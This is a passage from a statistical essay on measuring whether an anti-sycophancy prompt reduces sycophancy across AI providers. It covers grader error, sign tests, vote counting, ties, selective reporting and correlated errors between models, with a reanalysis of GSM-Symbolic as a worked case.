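For provider C without the prompt, this correction turns 24.6% back into 12%. It does not restore the lost power, because the division increases the estimated fall and its standard error by the same factor. Estimating sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels adds further uncertainty. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose includes both sources of error. In their formula, uncertainty about specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare, so in that case most of the responses the evaluator labels should be ones that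 are not sycophantic.

The correction is still needed when comparing two arms. Subtracting one arm from the other removes the constant part of the formula, the false-positive rate, but the difference is still multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which shrinks the measured effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of a sycophancy benchmark, concludes that the bias largely cancels because its grader's errors nearly all ran in one direction and were roughly equal across arms. However, the claim that the errors were equal rests on only 35 responses with a majority label, and the grader departed from that label on about six of them.

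Grader errors that differ between the arms, the problem Arawjo warned about, are more dangerous than errors that only shrink the effect. If a prompt makes responses blunter and this lowers the grader's false-positive rate from 14% to 10%, a model that was never sycophantic will seem to improve by 4 points. This could happen at every provider at once, since evaluators usually use the same grader for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a careless correction can go wrong. He compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was truly more accurate by 4.8 points, but the grader was much worse at judging its responses, and the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

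When Fiedler estimated the grader's errors separately for each model, one method recovered the right direction of the gap but exaggerated its size. Fiedler compared two models, but the same arithmetic applies to two arms. An evaluator who wants to correct for grader error therefore needs human labels from both arms, and preferably from every provider.

### Ways to get off the floor

The obvious remedy is to use harder items, but they don't raise every model's rate. PARROT includes a small trial with 100 open-ended questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. GPT-5's follow rate was 14%, about four times its rate on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1's rose from 10% to 27%, but GPT-4's fell from 80% to 63%. The format and scoring also changed. GPT-5 answered only 58% of these questions correctly without pressure, and deferring to an apparent expert on a question one can't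 answer is arguably not sycophancy.

Longer conversations seem more promising. In FIGS, whose simulated user keeps pressing the model, no baseline rate was below 26%, and 94% of the failures that the grader cited came after the model's first reply. A test with one message per item would probably have missed most of them. This suggests that a low baseline rate is often due to the test rather than the model. However, every item takes five replies, and two runs of the same scenario diverge because the simulated user reacts to what the model says. Pulipaka and colleagues found that rerunning the benchmark changed sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points.

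Graded scores take less work, because the evaluator can apply them to responses already collected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues score each response from 0, a strong challenge to the user, to 6, explicit validation. Two responses that both pass a yes-or-no test can still differ on this scale, so it can show a shift in a model that almost never fails outright. But the scale measures agreement of any kind, so a prompt that made a model contradict users who are right would also improve the score. A graded scale can also leave little room for improvement. On the 1-to-4 scale in FIGS, about 74% of Grok 4.6's conversations already had the best possible score without any special prompt. Graders are also less reliable on exact scores than on pass-or-fail verdicts. The grader in *PersistBench* matched the human score in 54% of cases and the human pass-or-fail verdict in 78%.

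Answer probabilities are a still finer measure, because they can reveal a drift towards the user even when the model's chosen answer stays the same. Çelebi and colleagues recorded how much probability models gave to each option. For GPT-4.1, the false claim raised the probability of the asserted answer by 0.02 on average, against 0.69 for GPT-4. But the measure suits multiple-choice questions much better than free-form advice, and several companies don't release the probabilities. PARROT has none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5-mini, two of the five models with the lowest follow rates, where the extra sensitivity would have been most useful.

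Longer conversations are probably the best of these options for testing a sycophancy prompt, because they raise the baseline rate by provoking the behaviour people worry about. A graded score is a sensible addition, as long as the evaluator also checks that the model still agrees with users who are right.

With any of these remedies, evaluators may be tempted to try out many items and keep the ones on which a model was sycophantic. This can create the appearance of an effect through *regression to the mean*. Suppose a model is sycophantic half the time on 100 items and 1% of the time on another 900. A first run would produce about 59 sycophantic responses, 50 from the first group and 9 from the second. If the evaluator keeps those 59 items and asks them again, the model will be sycophantic on about 25, or 43%. If the evaluator had added a useless prompt before the second run, the prompt would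 have appeared to reduce sycophancy from 100% to 43%.

The solution is to use the first run only to choose items and then discard its responses. The evaluator collects new responses to the chosen items both with and without the prompt, so chance no longer favours either arm. Choosing the items with a model outside the test is better still. FIGS started with two candidate scenarios for each slot and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. FIGS later evaluated the same model. This doesn't bias the measured effect of a prompt as long as the model's baseline comes from new conversations, but it may make DeepSeek look more sycophantic than it would on scenarios chosen with another model.

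The same problem arises when an evaluator excludes providers after seeing that their baseline counts were low. Some of the remaining providers will have had high baseline counts by chance, which makes the fall look bigger than it is. Low-baseline providers carry little weight in a pooled odds ratio anyway. An evaluator who still wants to exclude them should base that decision on a separate pilot run.

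## How much is it worth that every provider moves in the same direction?

All five models in the invented data gave fewer sycophantic responses with the prompt than without it. This is *directional consistency*, which means that the behaviour changed in the same direction in every model tested, whatever the size or significance of each change. The five results together are more convincing than any one alone, and the sign test is the simplest way to measure how much more.

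### The sign test

The evaluator records each provider's result as a fall or a rise and ignores its size. If the prompt has no effect with any provider, each result is equally likely to be a fall or a rise. The one-sided p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of getting at least as many falls as the evaluator observed. For five falls out of five, it is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, which is about 0.031. The two-sided p-value also counts five rises, which are equally likely, so it is twice as large, 0.0625.

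If four of five providers show a fall and one shows a rise, the one-sided p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. This treats each provider's result as a fair coin toss, which gives 32 equally likely outcomes. One of them has no rises and five have exactly one.

| Providers | All agree, one-sided p | All agree, two-sided p | One dissenter, one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
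| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

With three or four providers, the sign test can't reach the 5% level even if they all move in the same direction. A two-sided test needs at least six providers if all move the same way, or nine if one moves the opposite way.

When all five of five providers move in the same direction, the result is significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test (p = 0.031) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.0625), so an evaluator may be tempted to pick the one-sided test afterwards. As with a single provider, the evaluator has to choose before seeing the data, based on what they would do if all five providers showed a rise. A company that would drop the prompt, as it would after a mixed result, can use the one-sided test. A researcher who would publish the rises as a finding needs the two-sided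 test. The evidence is the same under both tests, so it would be silly to treat 0.031 as a discovery and 0.0625 as a failure.

The sign test ignores the size of each result, which makes it easy to use but discards a lot of information. In Yousefi and colleagues' audit of advice on quitting smoking, five of six models named medication more often with the prompt, and four of those rises were individually significant. The sign test still gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22, because it counts Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40-point rise and Grok's misleading 10-point drop equally.

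### Counting directions and counting significant results

An evaluator could instead count how many providers had a significant result. In the invented data none of them did, but this is only weak evidence that the prompt fails. If each test had 18% power, the figure calculated earlier for a halving at provider C, all five tests would miss a real halving 37% of the time (0.82⁵). If the prompt did nothing, all five would be non-significant 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which is only about twice as often.

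Both methods are forms of *vote counting*, in which each study gets one vote and the most common result wins. When the votes depend on significance and power is low, adding studies makes the method less likely to detect a real effect. Viechtbauer (2016), in slides for a talk on meta-analysis, credits this finding to the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin. At 18% power, the chance that most of the tests are significant is 18% with one provider, 9% with three, 4% with five and about 0.01% with 25, because the share of significant results gets closer to 18% as providers are added. Counting directions, by contrast, becomes more likely to detect the effect with more studies. If each of 25 independent providers had an 85% chance of showing a fall, a two-sided sign test would detect the effect about 97% of the time.

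Counting significant results can also make a useless intervention look effective. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online textbook, gives a hypothetical example in which two small studies, with 50 participants between them, find significant effects and a third, with 550, finds an effect close to zero. The vote is still two to one in favour. Counting directions has the same flaw, because it also gives a tiny study as much weight as a huge one.

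The *Cochrane Handbook* is a standard guide to combining the results of medical studies. In its chapter on alternatives to meta-analysis, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by significance "unacceptable". But they accept counts of direction when studies report only a direction, or measure their effects in ways that can't be combined. In their worked example, 10 of 12 made-up trials favour midwife-led care, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

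McKenzie and Brennan also warn that counting how many effects point in the same direction gives no information about the size of the effect, ignores the size of the studies and has less power than combining p-values. They prefer to combine effect sizes directly when those and their standard errors are available. An evaluator with the full counts for five providers can calculate both, so the sign test should at most be a supplement. They add that phrases such as "the majority of studies" are often unacknowledged vote counts, and "four of the five models improved" is also a vote count.

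The chapter also suggests reporting the proportion of results that favour the intervention, with a confidence interval. For five out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. This interval assumes that every study has the same chance of showing a positive result. *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence* (Nikolakopoulos, 2020) shows that this chance varies between studies, because it depends on each study's sample size as well as its true effect. The interval is therefore not a valid estimate of the share of providers on which the prompt works.

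In his most extreme example, 10 of 12 studies have a small true benefit and a 55% chance of showing it. The other two have a true harm so large that they appear beneficial only 5% of the time. Nominal 95% intervals contain the true proportion, 10 out of 12, only about 12% of the time, and a two-sided sign test is five times as likely to indicate harm as benefit (2.5% against 0.5%). He concludes that the two-sided test is unsuitable for deciding whether most effects are positive, and that even the one-sided test needs great caution.

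The example is less damaging to the sign test than it looks. Nikolakopoulos concedes that his scenarios are extreme, and an intervention with two large harms and ten slight benefits isn't obviously good on average. The coin-toss calculation also remains correct under the hypothesis that the prompt has no effect on any provider. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the prompt affects at least one provider, but it doesn't show how many it works on, let alone that it works on all of them.

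### How often would a real effect produce full agreement?

A p-value is calculated by assuming the prompt does nothing, so to judge what agreement is worth, the evaluator also has to know how often the providers would agree if the prompt worked. A test with 50 items per arm has about an 85% chance of showing a fall when the prompt halves a 12% rate. If all five providers had that chance and their results were independent, all five would show a fall 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the time. Even if the prompt worked equally well everywhere, at least one provider would show no fall more often than not.

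The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under one explanation divided by their probability under the other. For five falls it is 0.44/0.031, or about 14.

| Providers showing a fall (of 5) | Probability if the prompt halves the rate | Probability if it does nothing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 3% | 14 |
| 4 | 39% | 16% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 14% | 31% | 0.44 |
| 2 or fewer | 3% | 50% | 0.05 |

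A ratio of 14 is substantial. A sceptic who gave the prompt only a 10% chance of working this well, and otherwise expected no effect, would raise that to about 61%. But the ratio depends on how strong an effect the evaluator assumes. For a weaker prompt, with a 60% chance of showing a fall at each provider, five falls have a ratio of only 2.5. Five agreeing directions can never have a ratio above 32, which is the ratio for a prompt certain to show a fall at every provider.

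If sycophancy falls at four providers and rises at a fifth, the results still favour an effect. A rise at one provider has a 50% chance if the prompt does nothing and a 15% chance if it works, so it is weak evidence against an effect, by a factor of about 3.3. The four falls favour an effect by a factor of 8.4, which leaves a combined factor of 2.5 in favour. One rise among five models is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a prompt, because small tests seldom all agree. With eight providers, even a prompt that halved sycophancy in every model would show eight falls only 27% of the time.

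These ratios assume that the results are independent. That is doubtful here because all five models answered the same split of items. If the half tested with the prompt happened to be easier, the prompt would look better than it is for all five models.

### Ties and providers near the floor

The 85% figure is also too high for providers D and E. When a behaviour is rare, both arms often have the same number of cases, and such a tie is neither a fall nor a rise. The next table compares a prompt that halves each provider's baseline rate with one that does nothing, assuming the observed baseline rates are the true ones.

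| Provider | Baseline rate | Fall if halved | Fall if no effect | Tie if halved | Tie if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 93% | 45% | 3% | 9% |
| B | 18% | 88% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 12% | 81% | 44% | 8% | 12% |
| D | 6% | 68% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| E | 2% | 47% | 35% | 35% | 31% |

On these figures, a prompt that worked equally well at every provider would produce a fall at all five only about 21% of the time. A useless prompt would do so about 1.3% of the time, less than the 3% expected from coin tosses because some results would be ties. The likelihood ratio is about 17, close to the earlier 14. The sign test gives every fall equal weight, even though a fall at provider A is twice as likely if the prompt works and a fall at provider E is only 1.4 times as likely.

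If Provider E's one sycophantic answer had been acceptable, E would have tied. The evaluator would then have had four falls, a tie and no rises, and the p-value would have depended on how they handled the tie. *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) describes the main options. The method in many textbooks is to drop ties, which leaves four falls out of four and a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. An older method counts each tie as half a fall and half a rise. That gives 4.5 falls out of 5, for which the p-value lies between those for five falls (0.031) and four (0.19), and a cautious evaluator would use 0.19. If D and E had both tied, dropping the ties would give 0.125 and splitting them 0.19.

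Bian and colleagues propose a third option, which treats a tie as an outcome with its own probability and tests the number of falls minus the number of rises. In their simulations with ten pairs, where half the results were ties on average and the rest went in one direction four times as often as the other, this test detected the effect 31% of the time and the ordinary sign test 19%. For four falls and one tie, it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036. An evaluator could thus change whether the same five results count as significant by changing the rule for ties. The third option must also estimate the probability of a tie from the data, and five results are far too few for that.

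Dropping ties from a sign test can hide how many results were unclear. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) applied sign tests to a review of how warmer housing affects health. For general health, five studies pointed to an improvement, one pointed to a deterioration and one was unclear. For respiratory health, the first two counts were the same, but four studies were unclear. Both tests gave a two-sided p-value of 0.22 because they left out the unclear studies.

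A tie is stronger evidence at some providers than at others. At provider A, a tie would be about three times as likely if the prompt did nothing as if it worked, so dropping it would discard evidence against the prompt. At provider E, a tie is about equally likely whether or not the prompt works, so dropping it loses almost no evidence. It is probably best to fix a rule for handling ties before the test and report all three counts, for instance "four falls, one tie, no rises", along with the baseline of any provider that tied.

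### How selection can manufacture agreement

The sign test assumes that if the prompt has no effect, each provider is equally likely to move in either direction. Suppose the evaluator wrote the anti-sycophancy prompt while experimenting with provider A's model and revised it until that model improved. A's improvement was close to guaranteed, so only the results from the other four providers count as evidence. Four out of four gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, and the likelihood ratio drops from 14 to about 8. Testing A again on new items would show whether its improvement was real, but not whether a prompt fitted to A's model works on other providers' models.

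Testing several versions of a prompt and reporting only the best one does more harm. A useless prompt has a 1 in 32 chance of producing five falls. If an evaluator tries ten useless versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one produces five falls is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or 27%. With 22 versions it is about 50%. The true figures are lower for versions that differ by only a few words, because their results won't be independent. Someone who sees only the winning version can't tell how many others were tried.

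Leaving out models has a similar effect. If an evaluator tests a useless prompt on eight models, there is a 36% chance that sycophancy will fall in at least five, and the evaluator could publish those five as a unanimous result. Choosing which measure to report is worse. If the evaluator scores every response on three independent measures of sycophancy and reports whichever one fell for each provider, a useless prompt will appear to work on all five providers 51% of the time. Real measures of sycophancy probably overlap, which lowers this figure, but experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so an evaluator has many measures to choose from.

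Hilton Boon and Thomson advise against using the sign test when unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. McKenzie and Brennan let each study contribute only one outcome, and in their worked example they choose it by a rule set in advance. The equivalent for a prompt is to fix the wording, models and measure before collecting new responses. A useless prompt that got five falls through selection would have a 3% chance of getting five again in the new responses.

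### When agreement is suspicious

Too much agreement can itself suggest selection. Suppose a prompt works, and each of five providers has an 85% chance of showing a fall in a small test. More than half of such evaluations would include at least one provider that didn't show a fall, and five separate evaluations would all be unanimous less than 2% of the time. A reader who saw five unanimous evaluations could reasonably suspect that some results had gone missing. People also apply this excess-consistency argument to significant results. Five significant results out of five, at 18% power each, would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts.

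The argument is weak against a single evaluation with five falls, because an honestly reported test would produce that result 44% of the time, or 21% on the less generous figures. It also depends on knowing the true effect. If the prompt removes nearly all sycophancy from models with high baselines, every model should show a fall. Correlated results make unanimity more common even when nobody hides anything. A critic who applies the argument only to results that look suspicious is being selective too. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that the record is probably incomplete or the results dependent, so the prompt may still work.

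The sizes of the results can be more revealing than their directions. Independent z values should have a standard deviation of about 1, even if the true effect is the same everywhere. The five z values in the example all lie between 1.00 and 1.27, and they would fall that close together by chance well under 1% of the time. They do so here because the data were invented to illustrate a pattern. In a real evaluation, z values this close together would be a good reason to ask for the individual responses.

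## Are the providers separate pieces of evidence?

Under the sign test, five falls out of five have a probability of 1 in 32 if the prompt does nothing and the five results are independent. In the invented evaluation they aren't independent, because every model answered the same split of items. In an extreme case, 20 of the 100 items provoke sycophancy in every model and the other 80 provoke it in none. About 40% of the time, a random split puts more than half of those 20 items in the arm without the prompt, and all five models then show a fall even if the prompt does nothing.

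*Shared error* is chance or bias that moves several providers' results together. How much evidence their agreement provides depends largely on how much shared error there is.

### Where shared error comes from

Results from different providers can be correlated, most obviously because the tests share items. A shared grader can also correlate them by overrating the prompt's effect at every provider, as in the earlier example of blunter responses.

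A *confound* can do the same. This is something that changes along with the intervention and itself affects the outcome. For instance, an anti-sycophancy prompt might also make responses shorter, which leaves less room for praise. Praise would really fall, but an instruction to be brief might have had the same effect. Since every model receives the same prompt, the confound is present at every provider.

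The models may also resemble each other because their developers trained them on much the same text, or because one developer used *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation produced the two small models in Ku's LSAT study. The resemblance makes models more likely to fail on the same items. It can also make them respond to a prompt in the same way, which isn't an error. If provider D had trained its model on the outputs of provider A's model, both falls could be real, but D's would add little evidence about a sixth provider.

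A simple equation separates the errors that a larger test would reduce from those it wouldn't. For each provider:

estimated fall = true fall + B + S + e

B is shared bias, such as a grader's preference for blunt responses. S is shared sampling error, such as an unlucky split of the items, and e is the provider's own sampling error. With k providers and n items, the expected squared error of the average fall is:

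B² + σ<sub>S</sub>²/n + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(kn)

Adding providers shrinks only the last term. Adding items shrinks the last two, and neither does anything about B.

More data can even make shared bias more convincing. Suppose that none of the five models is ever sycophantic and the grader's false-positive rate falls from 14% to 10% with the prompt. With 50 items per arm, each model has about a 68% chance of showing a fall, and all five show one about 14% of the time. With 500 items per arm, all five show one about 87% of the time. (This assumes that the grader's mistakes on different models are otherwise independent.)

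### What correlation does to agreement

The chance of a unanimous result has a simple solution when the correlation between providers' errors is 0.5. Without shared bias, and if the prompt does nothing, each provider's estimated fall is S + e, the shared error plus the provider's own. If S and e come from the same bell curve, half the variance of each provider's error is shared, so the correlation between any two providers' errors is 0.5.

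Provider A shows a fall when S + e<sub>A</sub> is above zero, which means S is greater than −e<sub>A</sub>. All five providers show a fall only when S is greater than all five values from −e<sub>A</sub> to −e<sub>E</sub>. The bell curve is symmetrical about zero, so S and those five values are six independent draws from the same curve. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that S is the largest is 1/6.

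The number of falls equals the number of the other five values that are below S. S is equally likely to have any rank among the six values, so each count from zero to five falls has a probability of 1/6. Four or more falls would therefore occur a third of the time, compared with 19% if the errors were independent.

For k providers, the chance that all show a fall is 1/(k + 1). Eight unanimous providers would have a one-sided p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.004, and it would take 19 unanimous providers to reach 0.05. Other correlations have no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives these values for five providers:

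| Correlation between providers' errors | Chance of five falls if the prompt does nothing | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 0.75 | 27% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to raise the one-sided p-value above 0.05. The last column is 1 divided by the second. For example, if a useless prompt has a 1/6 chance of producing five falls, another prompt can make them at most 6 times as likely, even if it is certain to produce them.

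A realistic likelihood ratio is even lower. For a prompt that gives each provider an 85% chance of showing a fall, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of five falls from 44% to 60%. But for a useless prompt it raises that chance from 3% to 17%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 14 to about 3.6. The sceptic who gave the prompt a 10% chance of working would now raise that to about 29% instead of 61%.

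More items don't lower the correlation, because they shrink S and e in the same proportion. They do make a real effect easier to distinguish from both. If the prompt has no effect, five falls are just as likely with 5,000 items as with 50.

### How correlated are different models' errors?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Part of the gap is probably due to questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but this is still shared error for an evaluator who gives every model the same items.

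Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement between models on HELM, and about 7 on a second leaderboard with 349 models. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the errors of more accurate models coincided more often. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy. Testing the best model from each of five companies is therefore unlikely to give five independent results.

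The pattern also appears in specialised tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Several studies from 2026 report correlations directly, and the standard formula converts these into an effective number of independent models:

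effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation. The denominator is the same design effect that applies to repeated answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

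*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 for rough numerical estimates, and detected no increase for models of the same family. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.52. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language model graders, found that the correlation averaged 0.24 among the models it compared.

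| Study | Task | Average correlation | What five such models would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Grading model responses | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.5 |
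| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The software figure probably overstates shared error because it is based on the models' answers rather than their mistakes, and models also agree when they are all correct.

None of these studies measured the correlation between providers' errors in the estimated effect of a prompt, so the figure of 0.5 is an assumption. In the invented design, however, when the two arms use separate items and the prompt does nothing, this correlation equals the correlation between the two providers' responses to individual items. If the models of A and B are sycophantic on the same items, a split of items between the arms that makes the prompt look better than it is at one provider also does so at the other.

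This correlation is limited when one model fails much more rarely than the other. If provider A's model is sycophantic on 24% of items and provider E's on 2%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.25, even if A's model is sycophantic on every item where E's is. Averaged over all ten pairs of providers, the limit is about 0.55 at the observed baseline rates. Assuming 0.5 for the invented data is therefore pessimistic, because it would require almost complete overlap in the items on which the models fail. An evaluator with the individual responses could measure the correlation instead.

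### GSM-Symbolic: 20 models and the same 100 questions

A dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how shared error affects a real set of results. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They turned each question into a template and generated 50 variants with new names and numbers. They reported that all 25 models they tested did worse on the variants. They suggested that the original questions might have leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

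In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of these models using a mixed model, a regression that allows for some questions being harder than others. The change was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, and for only one, Microsoft's phi-2, after correction for 20 tests. The researchers concluded that the effect was far less common than the original study implied. All 20 models are small and old by current standards, so the case is useful here for its method, not as evidence about today's models.

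Their full results look rather different from that headline. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20:

| Provider | Models tested | Models that fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 | 9 | −3.9 |
| Mistral | 5 | 4 | −4.9 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | −7.3 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | −8.0 |

Finding 8 significant results out of 20 doesn't refute a general effect, because the individual tests had little power. No fall smaller than 6.9 points was significant, which suggests a standard error of about 3.5 points (6.9/1.96). If every model had truly lost 5.3 points, a test with that standard error would detect the loss about a third of the time. We would then expect six or seven significant results out of 20, compared with one if no model had truly changed.

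Falls in 19 of 20 models don't prove a general effect either. If the errors were independent, the one-sided p-value from the sign test would be 21/2²⁰, or about 0.00002. But every model's baseline came from the same 100 questions. If the original numbers in those questions happened to be a little easier than the average variant, every model would appear to get worse. Fixing this would take more templates, since additional variants would still be compared with only 100 originals.

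If the intervention had no effect and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 21 possible counts of falls would be equally likely. The chance of 19 or 20 falls would then be 2/21, or about 0.095. It would be about 0.06 at a correlation of 0.4 and about 0.02 at 0.25. The 19 falls could therefore be overwhelming or fairly weak evidence, depending on the correlation, which Długosz and colleagues don't report. They resampled the questions separately for each model, which is enough to test each model on its own but not to combine the 20 tests.

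The sizes of the falls are better evidence than their directions. If nothing had changed, eight or more significant falls out of 20 would occur only about 1% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.5. So accuracy on the variants probably fell in general, but explaining why it fell is harder.

The reanalysis found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly. This is a confound, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder for every model, whatever its ability to reason. More questions with the same bias toward larger numbers would have confirmed the fall in scores more firmly without showing what caused it.

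When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant falls in accuracy stopped being significant. This is weaker evidence for the confound than it may seem, because a small change in an estimate can be enough to remove significance. For Google's gemma-7b-it, the odds ratio moved only from 0.50 to 0.58 while the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.13, and all eight adjusted odds ratios still indicated a fall. The code prompts, with which the eight models wrote short Python programs and the computer did the arithmetic, provide stronger evidence. Accuracy fell in only four of the eight models with one version of the prompt and in six with the other. Regression to the mean explains some of this change, because the eight had been chosen for their significant falls, but the change also fits the idea that arithmetic was part of the problem.

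### When items vary more than models

Adding models is a poor substitute for adding items if the effect depends heavily on the item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier judgments in a conversation affect its later ones. Twelve models each judged 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, both in a fresh conversation and after a series of earlier judgments. On average, the earlier judgments made a "no" about 5 percentage points more likely.

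In his statistical analysis, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in this shift and differences between models for 2.6%. Most of the rest was variation within items and models. Because each item contributed about 133 measurements, even the 6.6% item share gives a design effect of about 9.7, so the 8,387 measurements carried only about as much information as 870 independent ones.

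The consequences are clearest in content moderation, which had thousands of responses but only 21 items. An ordinary test that treated every measurement as independent gave a p-value below 10⁻⁷. When Temkit resampled whole items, keeping all the models' results on each item together, the 95% interval ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. The ordinary test had not accounted for how much the result depended on those 21 items.

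The choice of items was the main source of uncertainty for a claim about the 12 tested models, but for a claim about models outside the study, the choice of models contributes about twice as much variance as the choice of items. Averaging over 63 items and 12 models divides the item variance by 63 but the model variance by only 12. That leaves 6.6%/63, or about 0.10%, from items and 2.6%/12, or about 0.22%, from models.

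### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

Giving both arms the same items prevents an unlucky split of items between them. If the prompt does nothing, the arms then differ only through random variation in each model's answers. That variation should be independent across providers, so the sign test's probability of 1 in 32 is roughly right again. Shared sampling error can return if the prompt helps on some items and hurts on others, because a set with too many items of one kind would push all the providers' results the same way. Both arms in GSM-Symbolic came from the same 100 problems, which didn't guarantee independent errors. Pairing also doesn't fix problems with the grader or remove confounds.

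The evaluator can measure the remaining shared sampling error by resampling the items. Each time, the evaluator draws a new set of items at random with replacement, uses that same set for all five models, and recalculates the five falls and their average. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the average varies and how closely the providers' falls move together.

A related method works for the invented data and gives a p-value without assuming any particular correlation between the models. The evaluator repeatedly splits the 100 items into two new random halves, keeping all five models' responses to each item together, and counts how often all five models show a fall. If the prompt does nothing, each new split is as likely as the original.

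Neither method can detect a shared bias, because the bias is present in every response. Resampling with replacement also works poorly for rare behaviour. Provider E had no sycophantic responses with the prompt, so no resample can show a rise in sycophancy for that provider.

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, two graders are worth about 1.4 independent ones. When all nine of his judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Picking a grader from another company doesn't reliably solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that graders from different model families didn't consistently make more diverse errors. If both graders score bluntness as honesty, their agreement hides the problem. Human labels from both arms are a better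 check.

Counting one vote per provider stops a company with many models from dominating the result. In the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis, this turns 20 models into four votes, and all four show a fall. The one-sided p-value for four falls out of four is 0.0625 if the providers are independent, but 0.2 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The four votes also share the same items, the same grader and any confound.

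It can also be unclear who counts as a provider. Temkit reports that his effect holds for each of five providers, but the fifth is a group of models that he ran locally, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. For two of the three Qwen models, the effect was in the opposite direction to the rest of the panel, as was the simple average of the three effect sizes. If Alibaba is counted separately, the effect no longer holds for every provider. An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake, by counting two providers when their models may not be separate evidence. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which an evaluator would naturally have counted as two providers, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

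Leaving out one provider at a time shows whether the result depends on any one provider. In the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis, dropping Microsoft reduces the average fall from 5.3 to 4.6 points, and dropping Google raises it to 6.5. Without Mistral, all 15 remaining models show a fall. No single provider is responsible for the pattern, but every subset still relies on the same 100 questions and the same larger numbers.

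## How should the results be pooled?

The sign test gives the invented data a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. It would give the same value if every provider's count had dropped by only one response: 12 to 11, 9 to 8, 6 to 5, 3 to 2 and 1 to 0. Pooling also uses the sizes of the changes, so it can distinguish the two cases. The first pooling method described below gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the invented data and about 0.47 for the one-response drops.

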